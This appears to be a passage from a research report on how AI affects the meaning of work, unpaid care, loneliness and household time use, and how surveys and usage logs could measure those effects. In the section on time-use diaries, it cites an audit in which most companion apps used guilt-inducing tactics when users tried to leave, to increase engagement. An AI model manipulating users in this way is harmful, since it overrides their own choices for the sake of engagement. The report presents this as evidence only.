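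Attributing the slogans to AI lowered the meaning of the task by 0.07 standard deviations. It also reduced the share of people who offered their own slogan by 3.4 percentage points, or about 13%, mainly because of the Dutch participants. The second result is closer to Gans's model, because the AI had apparently just done what participants were invited to do.

However, there is another possible explanation for this result. People rated the slogans as worse when they thought AI had written them. They may have found the task less meaningful because choosing between bad slogans seemed a waste of time, rather than because a machine had made human effort less valuable.

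Other experiments have had mixed results. In the studies that Nikolova and colleagues review, people rated imagined jobs as less meaningful when AI did the creative part, and the effect was stronger among those who value work for its own sake. But Abel and Johnson found that people who believed AI had written a story typed about 19% more words in a follow-up task than people who believed a human had written it. The game designers in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment lost some pride after seeing an AI make a game, but did not detectably enjoy the work less.

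These experiments lasted minutes or hours, and the participants' careers were not at stake. Repeated surveys of the same workers are more realistic. SmarterArticles reports a two-wave survey of information technology employees, published in November 2026, in which those who saw a greater risk of losing their jobs to AI were more likely to overwork and burn out. The link was strongest among those who found their work most meaningful. This suggests that finding work meaningful makes people more vulnerable to job insecurity, but it doesn't show that AI made their work less meaningful.

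### What people would need to give up their jobs

Surveys can also measure what work is worth beyond its pay by asking people how much money they would need to leave it. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Denmark, India, the UK and the US in June and July 2026. The polling organisation More in Common ran the survey with support from Google DeepMind. Jacobs is affiliated with both Oxford University and Google DeepMind, which has a commercial interest in how governments respond to AI's effects on work.

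His Work Values Index uses eight questions about what matters to people in their working lives. Two concern pay and benefits, and three concern intrinsic rewards, meaning purpose, learning and contributing to society. Two more concern community at work, and one concerns status or recognition. Jacobs put each worker in the category with the highest average score. The table shows the percentage of workers in each:

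| Country | Intrinsic | Community | Status | Pay and benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 30 | 28 | 22 | 19 |
| India | 35 | 22 | 27 | 15 |
| UK | 34 | 24 | 10 | 32 |
| US | 34 | 18 | 11 | 38 |
| All four | 33 | 23 | 17 | 26 |

The Indian figures come from an online sample in which 77% of people had degrees, so they are a poor guide to Indian workers in general. The share of people in each category hardly differs by income. Intrinsic motivation was the main category for 32% of people in low-income households and 34% in high-income ones, which is evidence against the idea that only well-paid professionals care about meaning.

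The claim that three-quarters of workers care most about something other than money is weaker than it looks because it depends on a tie-breaking rule. About a third of the classified workers gave equal top scores to two or three categories, and Jacobs assigned them to whichever category fewer people had rated so highly. Among all workers, 27.6% gave status the highest possible mark and 27.9% gave it to both pay and benefits, so someone who gave top marks to all three counts as motivated by status because of a gap of 0.3 percentage points. If every tie had involved pay and gone the other way, the share motivated mainly by money could have been as high as 58%. Jacobs reports that his comparisons between the groups hold up without the rule.

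The index also measures what people consider important in a job, which is not the same as what they get from it. A nurse could rate purpose as very important because her job provides it or because she misses it.

Jacobs then asked people whether they would quit for a guaranteed income, keeping benefits such as healthcare and pensions. The offers started at 60% of their salary and rose in steps of ten percentage points to 120%. About three-quarters said they would leave for their full salary or less, and 20% refused even 120%. Among intrinsically motivated workers, 23% refused every offer, compared with 14% of those motivated by pay.

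In Jacobs's model, the income someone needs in order to leave is:

income needed = salary + (non-monetary value of work − non-monetary value of life outside it)

Half of all workers would accept 80% of their salary or less to quit. On a salary of $60,000, that is $48,000, so the formula implies that the typical worker values life outside work $12,000 a year more than the job's non-monetary rewards. The job could still be meaningful, because the formula weighs its meaning against tiredness, commuting and lost time with family. If AI made people's free time more enjoyable, they would need less money to quit, and an analyst could mistake this for a loss of meaning at work.

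People who thought AI was likely to replace them would accept less money to leave their jobs. For each standard deviation increase in perceived risk, the income they would accept fell by about 2 percentage points of salary among workers motivated by pay, and by 3.4 points among those motivated intrinsically. This fits Gans's model, in which a capable machine weakens people's attachment to their work, especially if they care about meaning. It also fits the simpler explanation that someone who expects to lose her job soon gives up less by accepting a guaranteed income. The decline was steepest among people who valued their colleagues, which Gans's mechanism does not obviously explain. Jacobs acknowledges that his data can't show what caused the pattern.

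The links to politics were weaker. Neither a worker's category nor their expectation of being replaced by AI predicted whether they would vote for a right-wing or populist party. Workers motivated by pay were the most pessimistic about AI's effect on their country's politics. Workers who thought AI would probably replace them were less pessimistic about that effect than others, contrary to Jacobs's prediction. Many of them also expected AI to increase the number of jobs in their industry.

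Jacobs found more support for his prediction when he looked at people who expected AI to harm jobs across their industry. They were more pessimistic about its effect on politics, and this link was stronger among workers motivated by meaning, community or status than among those motivated by pay. But both questions ask whether AI's effects will be good or bad, so people who dislike AI in general would tend to answer both negatively. Jacobs argues that this can't explain the differences between groups. Even so, pessimism about AI's effect on politics may not lead people to vote or protest against AI.

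### Is fear of lost meaning already a loss?

Most polls ask what people expect, and they give much bleaker results than surveys of current work. Jacobs found that 81% of workers were satisfied with their jobs. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Human Purpose in Peril* (2026) reports that 64% of American adults agreed in September 2026 that AI would undermine people's sense of purpose and meaning. The following month, 62% expected most available jobs to become dull and unfulfilling.

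The wording of these questions matters a great deal. For the 64% figure, people had to choose whether AI would undermine purpose "by replacing human beings in most tasks" or help people find purpose by freeing them from routine tasks. Respondents who thought AI would replace only a few tasks, or would have mixed effects, had no suitable answer. When the October survey asked whether AI would make it easier or harder for workers to flourish and live meaningful lives in five years' time, only 34% of adults said harder and 26% said easier.

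In October, 65% agreed that a loss of meaning at work because of AI would cost people their purpose and dignity. Agreeing hardly amounts to predicting such a loss, because someone who is confident that AI will make work more interesting could also agree.

Whether such fears count as harm depends on what people fear and how it affects them now. A retired teacher who thinks AI will leave young people without a purpose is making a prediction, and may be no worse off herself apart from some worry. In Gans's model, a working illustrator who thinks a machine could replace her already gets less from drawing because of that belief, so her fear is a present loss as well as a prediction.

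Her loss would be real even if the forecast turned out to be wrong. The AI system's drawings might prove unusable, and she might keep her job for another twenty years. But if she believed the demonstration for the first five, she would have found her work less satisfying during those years. Researchers who waited for AI to replace illustrators before surveying them would record no harm.

It is less clear that every such loss should count against AI. Gans's measure of welfare includes satisfaction that depends on false beliefs, as SmarterArticles notes. If the illustrator had always overestimated how difficult she was to replace, any satisfaction she lost after an accurate demonstration would have rested on that mistake. People who care only about how life feels would still count this as a loss. Others would say that the satisfaction was less valuable to begin with, or that she is better off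 knowing the truth in time to change career. A survey cannot settle this disagreement, but it could ask about present satisfaction and future expectations separately so that readers could apply either view.

The September and October polls can't show how many people have already lost meaning or identity at work. They ask mainly about people in general, and respondents are more confident about themselves. Half of workers were extremely or very confident that they could adapt their skills to their current job, and 40% that they would control their own career path. Yet 52% of adults thought AI would leave most workers with little control over their futures. The polls are useful evidence of public anxiety, which may matter politically.

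### Small changes and missing baselines

If the fall of 0.07 standard deviations in the slogan experiment is a reasonable guide, an annual survey would need about 3,200 people each year to detect a similar fall across the whole workforce. A statistical office could do that, but detecting the same fall in a single occupation is much harder. Suh and Oh's analysis of where AI saved time included only 43 professionals in culture, arts and sport. Comparing two groups of that size would reliably detect only differences of about 0.6 standard deviations or more, over eight times the fall in the experiment.

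Repeating Jacobs's survey would not be very sensitive either. With about 1,600 classified workers in a country each year, it could reliably detect a change in the share motivated mainly by intrinsic rewards only if the change were nearly five percentage points or more. The income question may be more sensitive, because it records how strongly people are attached to their jobs, not just which category they belong to. But its lowest offer is 60% of salary, so it could not detect weakening attachment among people who would already accept that amount.

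Past automation suggests that the average meaningfulness of work changes slowly. According to SmarterArticles, a 2024 study of twenty European countries by Nikolova, Femke Cnossen and Boris Nikolaev found that an average increase of 389% in industrial robot use between 2005 and 2020 corresponded to a 3.5% loss of meaningfulness for the average worker. Spread evenly over those fifteen years, the loss is less than 0.25% a year. The change could be more sudden with AI, which may spread faster than robots did and whose demonstrations reach millions of people at once.

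Most of the surveys designed to study AI began too late to show a sudden change. Suh and Oh, Ranjit and colleagues, and Jacobs each surveyed people once, after chatbots had become common. In place of a baseline, Suh and Oh asked workers to recall how much they produced before using AI, but memories of output are unreliable, and memories of how meaningful a task felt are probably even less reliable.

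Some older surveys have a baseline. The European Working Conditions Survey, which interviews workers in many countries every few years, has long asked whether people feel they do useful work. In Gans's model, though, usefulness is the part of meaning that a machine leaves unchanged. It would be better to ask workers how much worse the result would have been if they had not done the job, which would measure the perceived fallback directly. Answers collected from 2027 could show further changes, but by then most workers would have heard what AI could do.

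## What could show AI's effect on care?

Unpaid carers, like paid workers, can value making a difference themselves. A man who cooks for his elderly mother every Sunday may care less about the meal than about being the one who makes it. AI could affect care like his in three ways. It could change the hours he spends, for example if a reminder app saves him a weekday trip to check that his mother has taken her pills. It could change the quality of care, if the app detects a missed dose that he would have overlooked. And it could change their relationship, if those trips were when they talked.

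In this example, the hours of care fall and its quality improves, but the relationship may suffer. Household production accounts and time diaries measure the hours, though some of their results are odd. They record almost nothing about quality, and little about the relationship beyond details such as who was in the room. Loneliness questionnaires come closer to measuring relationships, and several chatbot trials have used them.

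### How the UK account counts childcare

ONS calculates unpaid childcare from the number of children rather than by asking parents how long they spend on it. It multiplies that number by 24 hours a day, then subtracts the time children spend in formal care, such as nurseries and schools, and an allowance for older children being on their own. The remainder counts as unpaid childcare, including the hours when children are asleep. In its account for 2005 to 2014, ONS justifies this by the third-person test. It did not try to separate supervision from building a relationship with the child.

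The method counts every hour a child spends outside formal care as unpaid childcare. According to ONS, children under five spent an average of 720 of the 8,760 hours in 2019 in formal care, which leaves 8,040 hours, or 22 hours of unpaid care a day for each child. If a toddler spends one of those hours talking to an AI toy while her father reads the news, that hour counts as unpaid childcare, just as it would if he had spent it reading to her.

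AI could still move the figure indirectly. If parents replaced an after-school club with an AI tutor at home, formal hours would fall and unpaid childcare would rise, even if parents did no more than before. The pandemic had a similar effect on a larger scale. Formal care for under-fives fell to 380 hours per child in 2020, which by this arithmetic added 340 hours of unpaid care, or about 4%. Parents did have that extra responsibility, but the figure doesn't show how they and their children spent the time.

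Parents might also be willing to leave a 12-year-old alone for longer if an AI home monitoring system reassured them. ONS would then have to change its allowance for time alone, or the account would keep crediting parents with care for hours when they were out.

The monetary value of unpaid childcare is even less informative, because it depends heavily on what childminders charge. Between 2005 and 2014 that value rose by 74.5%, while the hours of unpaid childcare grew by 4.9% and the hourly price of a childminder in England rose by 61%.

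### What diaries add

The ATUS measures what parents do more closely. BLS counts playing with a child, reading together and helping with homework as childcare. It counts watching television with a child as leisure and making a child's breakfast as a household activity. In 2025, adults living with a child under 13 also averaged 5.1 hours a day of secondary childcare, which is looking after a child while doing something else. That included 1.9 hours during leisure and 1.2 hours during household activities.

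If a mother who reads to her son for 20 minutes each evening starts leaving this to an AI storyteller while she washes up, her main childcare time falls by 20 minutes and her secondary childcare time rises by 20. The UK account would not show this change. Her diary would, but it would look the same if the boy were watching cartoons, so it would show that she had withdrawn some of her attention but not what had replaced it.

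If a mother and son make up a story with a chatbot, how their time is classified probably depends on how she describes it. "Playing with my son" is childcare, but "using the computer with my son" could be leisure, even though the relationship may be the same in both cases.

A modest change in childcare would also be hard to detect in the ATUS. On an average day in 2025, 17.3% of Americans aged 15 or over spent time caring for children in their household, for an average of 2.09 hours. Averaged over everyone in that age group, that is about 22 minutes. On the same assumptions as for household management, the smallest change between years that the survey could reliably detect is about 3.6 minutes, or a sixth of that average. Helping with homework and reading stories are only part of childcare, so AI could take over a good deal of both without producing a detectable fall.

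Britain's online diary separates developmental childcare, broadly activities such as reading or playing with a child, from other childcare. The developmental category is closer to what people worry about losing. But the Scottish Government says that in the 2023 survey the non-developmental category could include developmental childcare done alongside something else. If a father helps with homework while cooking, that time may not count as developmental, in which case the developmental total wouldn't fall if a chatbot took over.

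### Why the value of adult care rose

A care statistic can change a lot for reasons unrelated to care. In the December 2025 edition of the ONS account, the value of unpaid adult care in the UK rose by 24% between 2019 and 2020, and by 81% between 2019 and 2023. But the volume of care, which leaves out price changes, grew much less, and ONS attributes much of the growth in value to prices. ONS revised the whole account in its November 2026 edition, so the 81% figure may have changed.

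ONS bases the price on the cost of residential care. If AI helped care homes cut their prices, the measured value of a man's work looking after his wife at home would fall, just as the measured value of the couple's paperwork fell when bookkeepers charged less.

Recorded hours of care can miss improvements in a carer's life. According to ONS, people who need care around the clock accounted for 89.7% of all adult-care hours in 2016, up from 86.9% in 2005. A fall detector that let a husband caring for his wife go out for an afternoon could matter a great deal to him, but if she still needed someone on call day and night, the recorded hours might not change.

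Australia's figures depend even more visibly on definitions. The Australian Bureau of Statistics (ABS) paper *Update to measuring unpaid care in the Labour Account* (2026) extended unpaid care to include chores such as gardening and home repairs. It counts half the time people spend on these chores if a child under 15 lives in the household or if they care for an adult. The chores make up 8.3% of adult-care hours, so a robot lawnmower could reduce recorded care without anyone receiving worse care. The choice of wage affects the figures more. ABS's *5 new insights into unpaid care* (2026) values one quarter's unpaid care at A$461.1 billion using replacement wages and at A$306 billion using the minimum wage.

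### Who looks after older Americans

The United States has better data on who provides care. Since 2011, interviewers for the American Time Use Survey (ATUS) have asked people whether they look after anyone with a condition related to ageing, and which activities in their diary involved that care. The published figures cover care for people aged 65 or over. Keeping someone company and being available in case they need help both count, so an evening watching television with a frail parent can be recorded as eldercare. These questions therefore capture more of the relationship between carer and parent than most official measures do.

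BLS's *Unpaid Eldercare in the United States* (2025) found that 38.2 million people provided eldercare in 2023–24. On the days they gave care, 39% did so during leisure activities, for an average of 1.3 hours, and 22% while socialising. If AI companions began to replace visits, these figures should fall.

The table compares the latest results with those in the 2019 and 2023 editions of BLS's *Unpaid Eldercare in the United States*. The last row multiplies the number of providers by the share giving care on an average day and by the hours they spent.

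| | 2017–18 | 2021–22 | 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People providing eldercare | 40.4 million | 37.1 million | 38.2 million |
| Share of people aged 15 or over | 16% | 14% | 14% |
| Share of providers giving care on an average day | 26% | 28% | 28% |
| Hours of care on those days | 3.4 | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| Total hours a day (approximate) | 36 million | 37 million | 42 million |

Fewer people provided eldercare in 2023–24 than in 2017–18, but together they appear to have provided more care. Seeing both changes requires tracking the number of carers as well as the total amount of care.

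Average eldercare time has risen by 18 minutes since ChatGPT's release, from 3.6 to 3.9 hours, but the increase may be sampling error. BLS identified about 2,500 eldercare providers in 2023–24, of whom about 700 would have given care on their diary day. If the standard deviation of their hours is about equal to the average, two surveys of this size could reliably detect only changes of about 35 minutes or more.

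The figures also arrive late. BLS pools two years of interviews to get enough carers, and it published the 2023–24 results in September 2025, nearly three years after the first interviews. The figures come only from the people giving care, so they can show that a daughter spent two hours with her mother, but not whether her mother enjoyed it.

### Can a chatbot make people less lonely?

Researchers have tested AI's effect on relationships mostly by asking people how lonely they feel, and the answer depends on when they ask. The study most favourable to chatbots is *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, a 2024 preprint in which people reported feeling less lonely after short conversations with a chatbot, repeated over a week. In one of its experiments, participants answered the loneliness questions just before and just after a 15-minute chat, so it measured immediate relief.

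A longer trial with a more demanding comparison found no such benefit. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a study of 296 first-year university students. Every day for two weeks, they either texted another first-year student they didn't know, chatted with a supportive AI friend, or wrote a one-sentence journal entry. Only those who texted another student felt less lonely afterwards. Chatting with the AI was no better than journaling at reducing loneliness, although students were in a less negative mood after chatting with it than after journaling.

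Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but students were more likely to express empathy in return when their partner was a person. Ruo-Ning Li, the lead author, suggests that people need to give support as well as receive it. If she is right, an AI that met all of an old man's practical and emotional needs could still leave him worse off, because nobody would need anything from him. The trial did not test this explanation directly.

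Researchers at MIT and OpenAI, ChatGPT's maker, ran the largest of these trials, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned people to nine groups, each combining one format (text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice) with one type of topic (personal, impersonal or the person's own choice).

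Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, but people also socialised slightly less. Neither change can be attributed to ChatGPT, because every group used it and the time of year could have affected everyone. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a companion paper, lists the questions the researchers registered in advance, which compare types of chatbot and conversation but don't ask whether people are better off without a chatbot.

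Those differences were small. People who used either voice ended up less lonely than those who typed, and people who discussed personal topics ended up lonelier than those who chose their own topics. The gaps were 0.03 to 0.04, or about a twentieth of a standard deviation if these are points on the study's four-point loneliness scale.

The trial's most quoted result is that people who spent longer with ChatGPT each day were lonelier and socialised less at the end, even after adjustment for their starting levels. But the researchers assigned the type of conversation participants had, not how long they talked. Someone whose partner moved out in the second week might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more as a result. The average participant also used it for only 5.3 minutes a day, so the trial provides little evidence about people who spend whole evenings with an AI companion.

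*Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained use of AI companions predicts less contact with people and, through that, lower wellbeing. This fits the heavy-use result, but it doesn't establish whether the AI use came first.

A smaller trial shows why a comparison activity matters. Guingrich and Graziano's *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) had people either chat to an AI companion or play word games for three weeks. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), which summarises the 183-person trial, reports that the word games were more habit-forming. Without the word-game group, continued chatting after the trial might have looked like evidence of addiction.

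### What happened when people gave up AI

Taking AI away from people who already use it gives a better test of its effect on everyday life. For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They paid a random half to give up AI assistants for two weeks and the rest to give them up for one day. A browser extension blocked the main AI sites.

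Participants who gave up AI for two weeks became 0.10 standard deviations less lonely relative to the others and saw more people in person. Their working time did not change detectably. Most participants had used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and relationships or personal reflection made up 3.2% of their conversations. So the effect, if real, doesn't come mainly from people treating a chatbot as a friend.

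Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI replaces small requests for help, such as asking a relative for a recipe. When they asked the two-week group how their social lives had changed, 7.7% of the answers described turning to people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI. Another 42.3% reported little or no change. A mother whose son stops ringing to ask how long to roast a chicken loses that contact with him, even if she has never used a chatbot. The trial did not survey people like her, so it may have missed part of the effect on relationships.

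The result is suggestive but fragile. Zhao and colleagues chose their sample size to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, three times the size of the effect they found, although repeated surveys made their estimates more precise. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, against 14% of the two-week group, who could earn an $80 bonus instead of $5.71. Adjusting for dropout gave similar results. Participants also knew which group they were in, so those who gave up ChatGPT for two weeks may have reported feeling more sociable because they expected to.

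The gap in loneliness persisted two weeks after the trial, at 0.16 standard deviations. By then, ChatGPT use did not differ significantly between the groups, according to usage records that some participants shared. Perhaps people had renewed friendships that lasted. But about 30% of the original participants did not answer the follow-up survey, so those who did may not be typical.

Zhao and colleagues found no significant change in people's emotional state or general psychological wellbeing. This may be their most useful finding for measurement, because a survey that asked only how happy people felt yesterday, or how satisfied they were with life, could easily have missed an effect on people's relationships.

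All these trials recruited adults who could fill in a questionnaire, and none was about people who depend on care. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior author of the student trial, suggests that AI companions might help more isolated people, such as the elderly. Fang and colleagues found that older participants tended to become more emotionally dependent on the chatbot, but this was an exploratory result in a group with an average age of 40. Neither is a good guide to how a widower of 85 or a child of four would respond.

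### Asking the person who receives care

The most direct way to measure the quality of care is to ask the person receiving it. Researchers could ask people whether they get the help they need, have enough company, and would rather a person did something that a machine now does. Their answers could differ sharply from their carers'. A son might report that a monitoring system has relieved him of a daily visit, while his mother reports that she now goes days without seeing anyone.

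Using the ATUS to find care recipients would be expensive. Of its eldercare providers, 79% look after only people they don't live with, so BLS would have to trace and interview someone at another address. BLS has already ruled out interviewing a second person in the same household because of the cost. The UK could do this more cheaply, because the survey ONS uses for adult care already asks about care received and could add a question or two.

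Some of the answers would be unreliable. A woman who depends on her daughter may not want to criticise her, particularly if the daughter is sitting beside her. People with advanced dementia may be unable to answer, and if a relative answers for them, the survey again records the carer's opinion. Trained observers could rate how engaged or distressed people seemed, as they could for young children, but sending them into thousands of homes would cost far more than a telephone survey and intrude on private moments.

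### Adding loneliness to national surveys

A loneliness scale is cheaper because it can be short. The OpenAI and MIT trial used a version with only eight questions. Statistical offices could add one to a large existing survey and track the results over time.

Sample size would again be a problem. To reliably detect a rise in loneliness of 0.10 standard deviations among the people AI affects, a survey would need about 1,600 people a year if AI affected everyone, but about 39,000 if it affected only one adult in five. Asking about AI use would help identify those affected, but would miss people like the mother with the roast chicken recipe.

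People also disagree about what a lower loneliness score would mean. A widow who feels less lonely because she talks to a chatbot every evening has gained something. But if her family visit less often because she seems content, her loneliness score could improve while her relationships weakened. Fang and colleagues asked about loneliness and contact with people separately, and a national survey should do the same. Even then, people would disagree about whether the widow was better off.

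### Recording machine company in diaries

BLS could add an AI system or robot to its list of possible answers about who was present. Researchers could then see whether time with machines is replacing time with people, and for whom.

The simplest way of doing this would be to record an evening with a chatbot as "with an AI" instead of "alone", but that would distort an existing statistic. The time Americans spend alone would appear to fall even if they spent no more time with other people. A separate question about machines would avoid this but make the interview longer. Some people would be embarrassed to answer it, and others wouldn't think of a voice assistant as company.

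More time with a machine would not show that people valued it. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites an audit in which five of six major companion apps responded to users' goodbyes with tactics such as making them feel guilty for leaving. These tactics significantly increased engagement, so a time-use diary could record an hour with an app when the user had meant to stop after ten minutes.

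BLS could ask respondents whether a child in their care was using an AI system during secondary childcare. That would begin to show what fills those 5.1 hours a day without interviewing the children. But a father cooking in the next room may not know whether his daughter is watching a cartoon on her tablet or talking to an AI system.

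## Do records of AI use give an earlier signal?

Software on the daughter's tablet could record what she was doing without anyone having to ask her father. Companies already keep records like this for very many people, and publish summaries of some of them within weeks. These summaries show what people do with AI in more detail than a diary can, but it is much harder to tell from them whether anyone is better or worse off.

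### Browsing on home computers

The most thorough attempt is *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026). It uses data from Comscore, a company that measures website audiences and gives households incentives, such as free software, to let it track their browsing. The data cover home computers in over 200,000 US households from 2021, nearly two years before ChatGPT's release, to 2024. The main estimates compare 2022 with 2024 for 42,886 households.

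Blank and colleagues had a language model label the 160,000 most visited websites as productive, leisure, mixed or advertising. Productive sites are those people use for tasks such as studying, shopping and looking for a job. Google and Amazon count as productive, Facebook and Instagram as leisure, and YouTube as mixed.

By late 2024, 16% of households had opened ChatGPT at least once on a home computer. Their leisure browsing had grown by about 48% and their productive browsing by about 71% relative to other households. ChatGPT may not have caused either increase. For example, someone who has just lost a job may start using ChatGPT to write cover letters and also spend more time on job sites.

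To get around this problem, Blank and colleagues predicted who would adopt ChatGPT from households' browsing in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. They used the language model to list five main activities for each website and estimate how many ChatGPT could do (all five for Wikipedia, none for Facebook). A household's exposure is the share of its 2021 browsing time spent on sites that scored four or five.

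Households whose exposure was one standard deviation higher were about 2.5 percentage points more likely to have used ChatGPT by the end of 2024. Their leisure browsing also grew by about 4% more. If exposure affects leisure browsing only by leading people to ChatGPT, then 2.5 extra adopters in every hundred households must account for the whole difference:

effect of adopting ChatGPT ≈ 0.038 ÷ 0.025 ≈ 1.5

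The result is in natural logarithms, so 150 log points means that adopters spent about 4.5 times as long on leisure sites as they otherwise would have. The table converts the main estimates in the same way and adds 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published t-statistics.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of adopting ChatGPT | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Leisure browsing time | 4.5 times as much | 1.1 to 18 times |
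| Productive browsing time | No change | 0.4 to 2.8 times |
| All browsing time | 3.5 times as much | 1.3 to 9.5 times |
| Leisure share of browsing | Up 31 percentage points | 16 to 45 points |

The rise in the leisure share is the best supported of these results. The finding that productive browsing did not change is weak, because the data are also consistent with it having fallen by more than 60% or nearly tripled.

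### Are the browsing estimates believable?

A 4.5-fold increase would turn one hour of leisure browsing a day into four and a half. Among low-income households, the same method gives an increase of 453 log points, or about 93 times. That would turn 20 minutes a day on leisure sites into an impossible 31 hours. Among middle- and high-income households, the change in leisure time was not statistically significant.

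The method can produce such numbers because it divides by 0.025, which magnifies any error. If exposed households' leisure browsing had grown by 1% for some reason other than ChatGPT, the estimate would be too high by 40 log points. For example, a teenager who used homework sites heavily in 2021 would give her family a high exposure score, and by 2024 she might be out of school with more time for games.

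Blank and colleagues compared households of similar age and income in the same region, and adjusted for the kinds of sites they visited in 2021. They found that more and less exposed households followed similar trends in 2022, and that the gap in leisure browsing opened mainly in 2024, as more people took up ChatGPT. These checks make the direction of the effect more credible, although they would not account for a student leaving school in 2023.

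In the half hours when people used ChatGPT, about 80% of their browsing time went to productive sites, 25 percentage points more than among similar people who never used it. Adopters also spent a smaller share of their time on search engines. So it is quite plausible that ChatGPT speeds up chores and leaves more time for leisure. Similarly, the Korean workers in Suh and Oh's study took most of their saved time as leisure on the job.

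Blank and colleagues also estimated how much faster the chores had become. To learn how people divide extra time online, they looked at rainy periods, when people stay in and browse more. A 10% increase in total browsing went with about 9% more productive browsing and 14% more leisure browsing. On that pattern, a rise of 151 log points in leisure browsing should have come with a rise of about 102 in productive browsing, but the actual rise was one. In their model, the 101-point gap means people got more done in the same time, which gives the higher headline estimate, an efficiency gain of 176%. The lower headline estimate, 76%, allows for ChatGPT making leisure browsing more efficient too. Other assumptions they consider give gains as small as 1%.

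Even these percentages understate the speed-ups the model implies. People who can do a task faster will also do more of it, so the time they spend on it falls by less than the speed-up. Blank and colleagues report efficiency gains after scaling them down for this response. With their preferred scaling factor of about 0.16, the missing 101 log points imply a true speed-up of about 625 log points, or roughly 500-fold, which would cut an hour-long task to seven seconds. The 76% figure implies a 32-fold speed-up, which would cut it to about two minutes. Workplace experiments have found gains of roughly 25% to 56%. The most likely explanation is that the 4.5-fold rise in leisure browsing is too large, and that this error inflates the model's results.

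Schubert, in *The largest productivity impact of AI may be happening at home*, uses the results to argue that private benefits may matter as much as AI's effects on jobs. He criticises a New York bill that would stop chatbots from giving some kinds of professional advice. The estimates offer limited support for these arguments, because more leisure browsing does not necessarily make people's lives better. The leisure category includes social media and pornography as well as games and sport. Comscore's data also omit phones and everything people do offline, so someone who switches from watching films on television to streaming them on a laptop would show an increase in leisure browsing without having any more leisure.

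The method's clear strength for early warning is that it follows the same households from before ChatGPT's release, which the ATUS can't do. But several people may share a home computer, so the data can't show whether a father's extra leisure displaced his daughter's homework.

### What chatbot companies can see

OpenAI and Anthropic can see what people ask their chatbots because they hold the conversations. For a 2025 study, OpenAI's researchers used software to sort ChatGPT messages by topic without anyone reading them. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues report in *What is Generative AI Worth?* (2026) that practical guidance, writing and seeking information made up more than three-quarters of consumer messages.

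OpenAI has since turned that study into a regular series called Signals. OpenAI's guide to the data describes a sample of 100,000 messages a month from adults with individual accounts. A language model labels each message by topic, by whether it relates to work, and by whether the user is asking for information, wanting something done or expressing a thought. Results appear quickly, and on 26 October 2026 OpenAI's *Signals individual data* already covered September.

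Samples this large make small changes detectable. Suppose 3% of messages concern relationships and personal reflection, about the share among the ChatGPT users in Zhao and colleagues' trial. The smallest detectable change from one month to the next is then about 0.2 percentage points, before allowing for the noise OpenAI adds to protect privacy. A wellbeing survey is far less sensitive, but the message sample is worldwide, so it would dilute a change confined to one country.

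Anthropic's records are even more detailed. Since its June 2026 report, the company has sampled conversations with its Claude models every day (Anthropic, 2026). Personal use rises from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, when people ask more often for emotional support and medical information. Requests for recipes peak at 6 p.m. On 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, conversations about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. Of the available measures, these records best show when families use AI for paperwork.

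But knowing what someone used a chatbot for does not reveal how it affected them. A son who asks how long to roast a chicken may have saved himself a web search, or may have skipped a call to his mother. OpenAI's software would label his message as cooking either way. If his 14-year-old sister asked for help with her homework, her message would not be in the sample, because OpenAI leaves out children. The logs also would not show an illustrator who refuses to use AI and is losing clients to it.

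An increase in use is equally hard to interpret. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) shows that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up, and presents its findings as evidence of "how AI is benefiting a large swath of humanity". People may well send more messages because ChatGPT is useful to them, but they would also send more if they had become dependent on it.

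The published figures can also mislead. OpenAI's guide to its first release lists only shares and rankings, with no totals. If the number of messages about loneliness doubled while all messages tripled, the published share would fall by a third. The share of work-related messages fell between July 2024 and December 2025, according to Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026). People may be using ChatGPT more in their private lives, or workers may have moved to company accounts, which the data exclude.

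Anthropic acknowledges that its logs gave little insight into Claude's impact beyond the conversation, and in April 2026 it began surveying users as well. It linked about 9,700 people's answers to samples of their conversations. Those who delegated most to Claude were the most optimistic about their pay, job security and the meaning of their work. Other records lack this link between use and experience, but the respondents are unlike workers in general. About 30% had computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of US workers, and Anthropic excluded infrequent users. A typist whose job had disappeared would have been very unlikely to take part.

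### Paying people to give up AI

Economists can also estimate what a free service is worth by asking how much money people would need to go without it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues surveyed American users of generative AI in July 2025 and March 2026. They asked each person whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for one sum, chosen at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500.

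The share of people who refuse at each price forms a demand curve. The median is the price at which half would accept, and the average is the area under the curve up to $500. In March 2026 the median was about $11 a month and the average was $124.50. The average is much higher because a minority value AI very highly. The 12% who refused even $500 account for at least $60 of it.

Multiplying the average by 115 million users and 12 months gives $172 billion a year. Economists call this consumer surplus, the value people get from something beyond what they pay for it. The estimate was $116 billion in July 2025. An earlier one by Collis and Brynjolfsson, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), was $97 billion for 2024. Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?* puts the total at $183 billion in the latest round, from July 2026. The average value per user fell slightly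 after March, so the growth came from more users.

The method fills a gap in household production accounts, which give a free chatbot no value, but the answers are hypothetical. The blog Sex, Drugs and Economics (2025) points out that in some of the team's earlier experiments, participants might really have had to give up the service. Nobody in the AI survey had to, and people may answer differently when the money is real.

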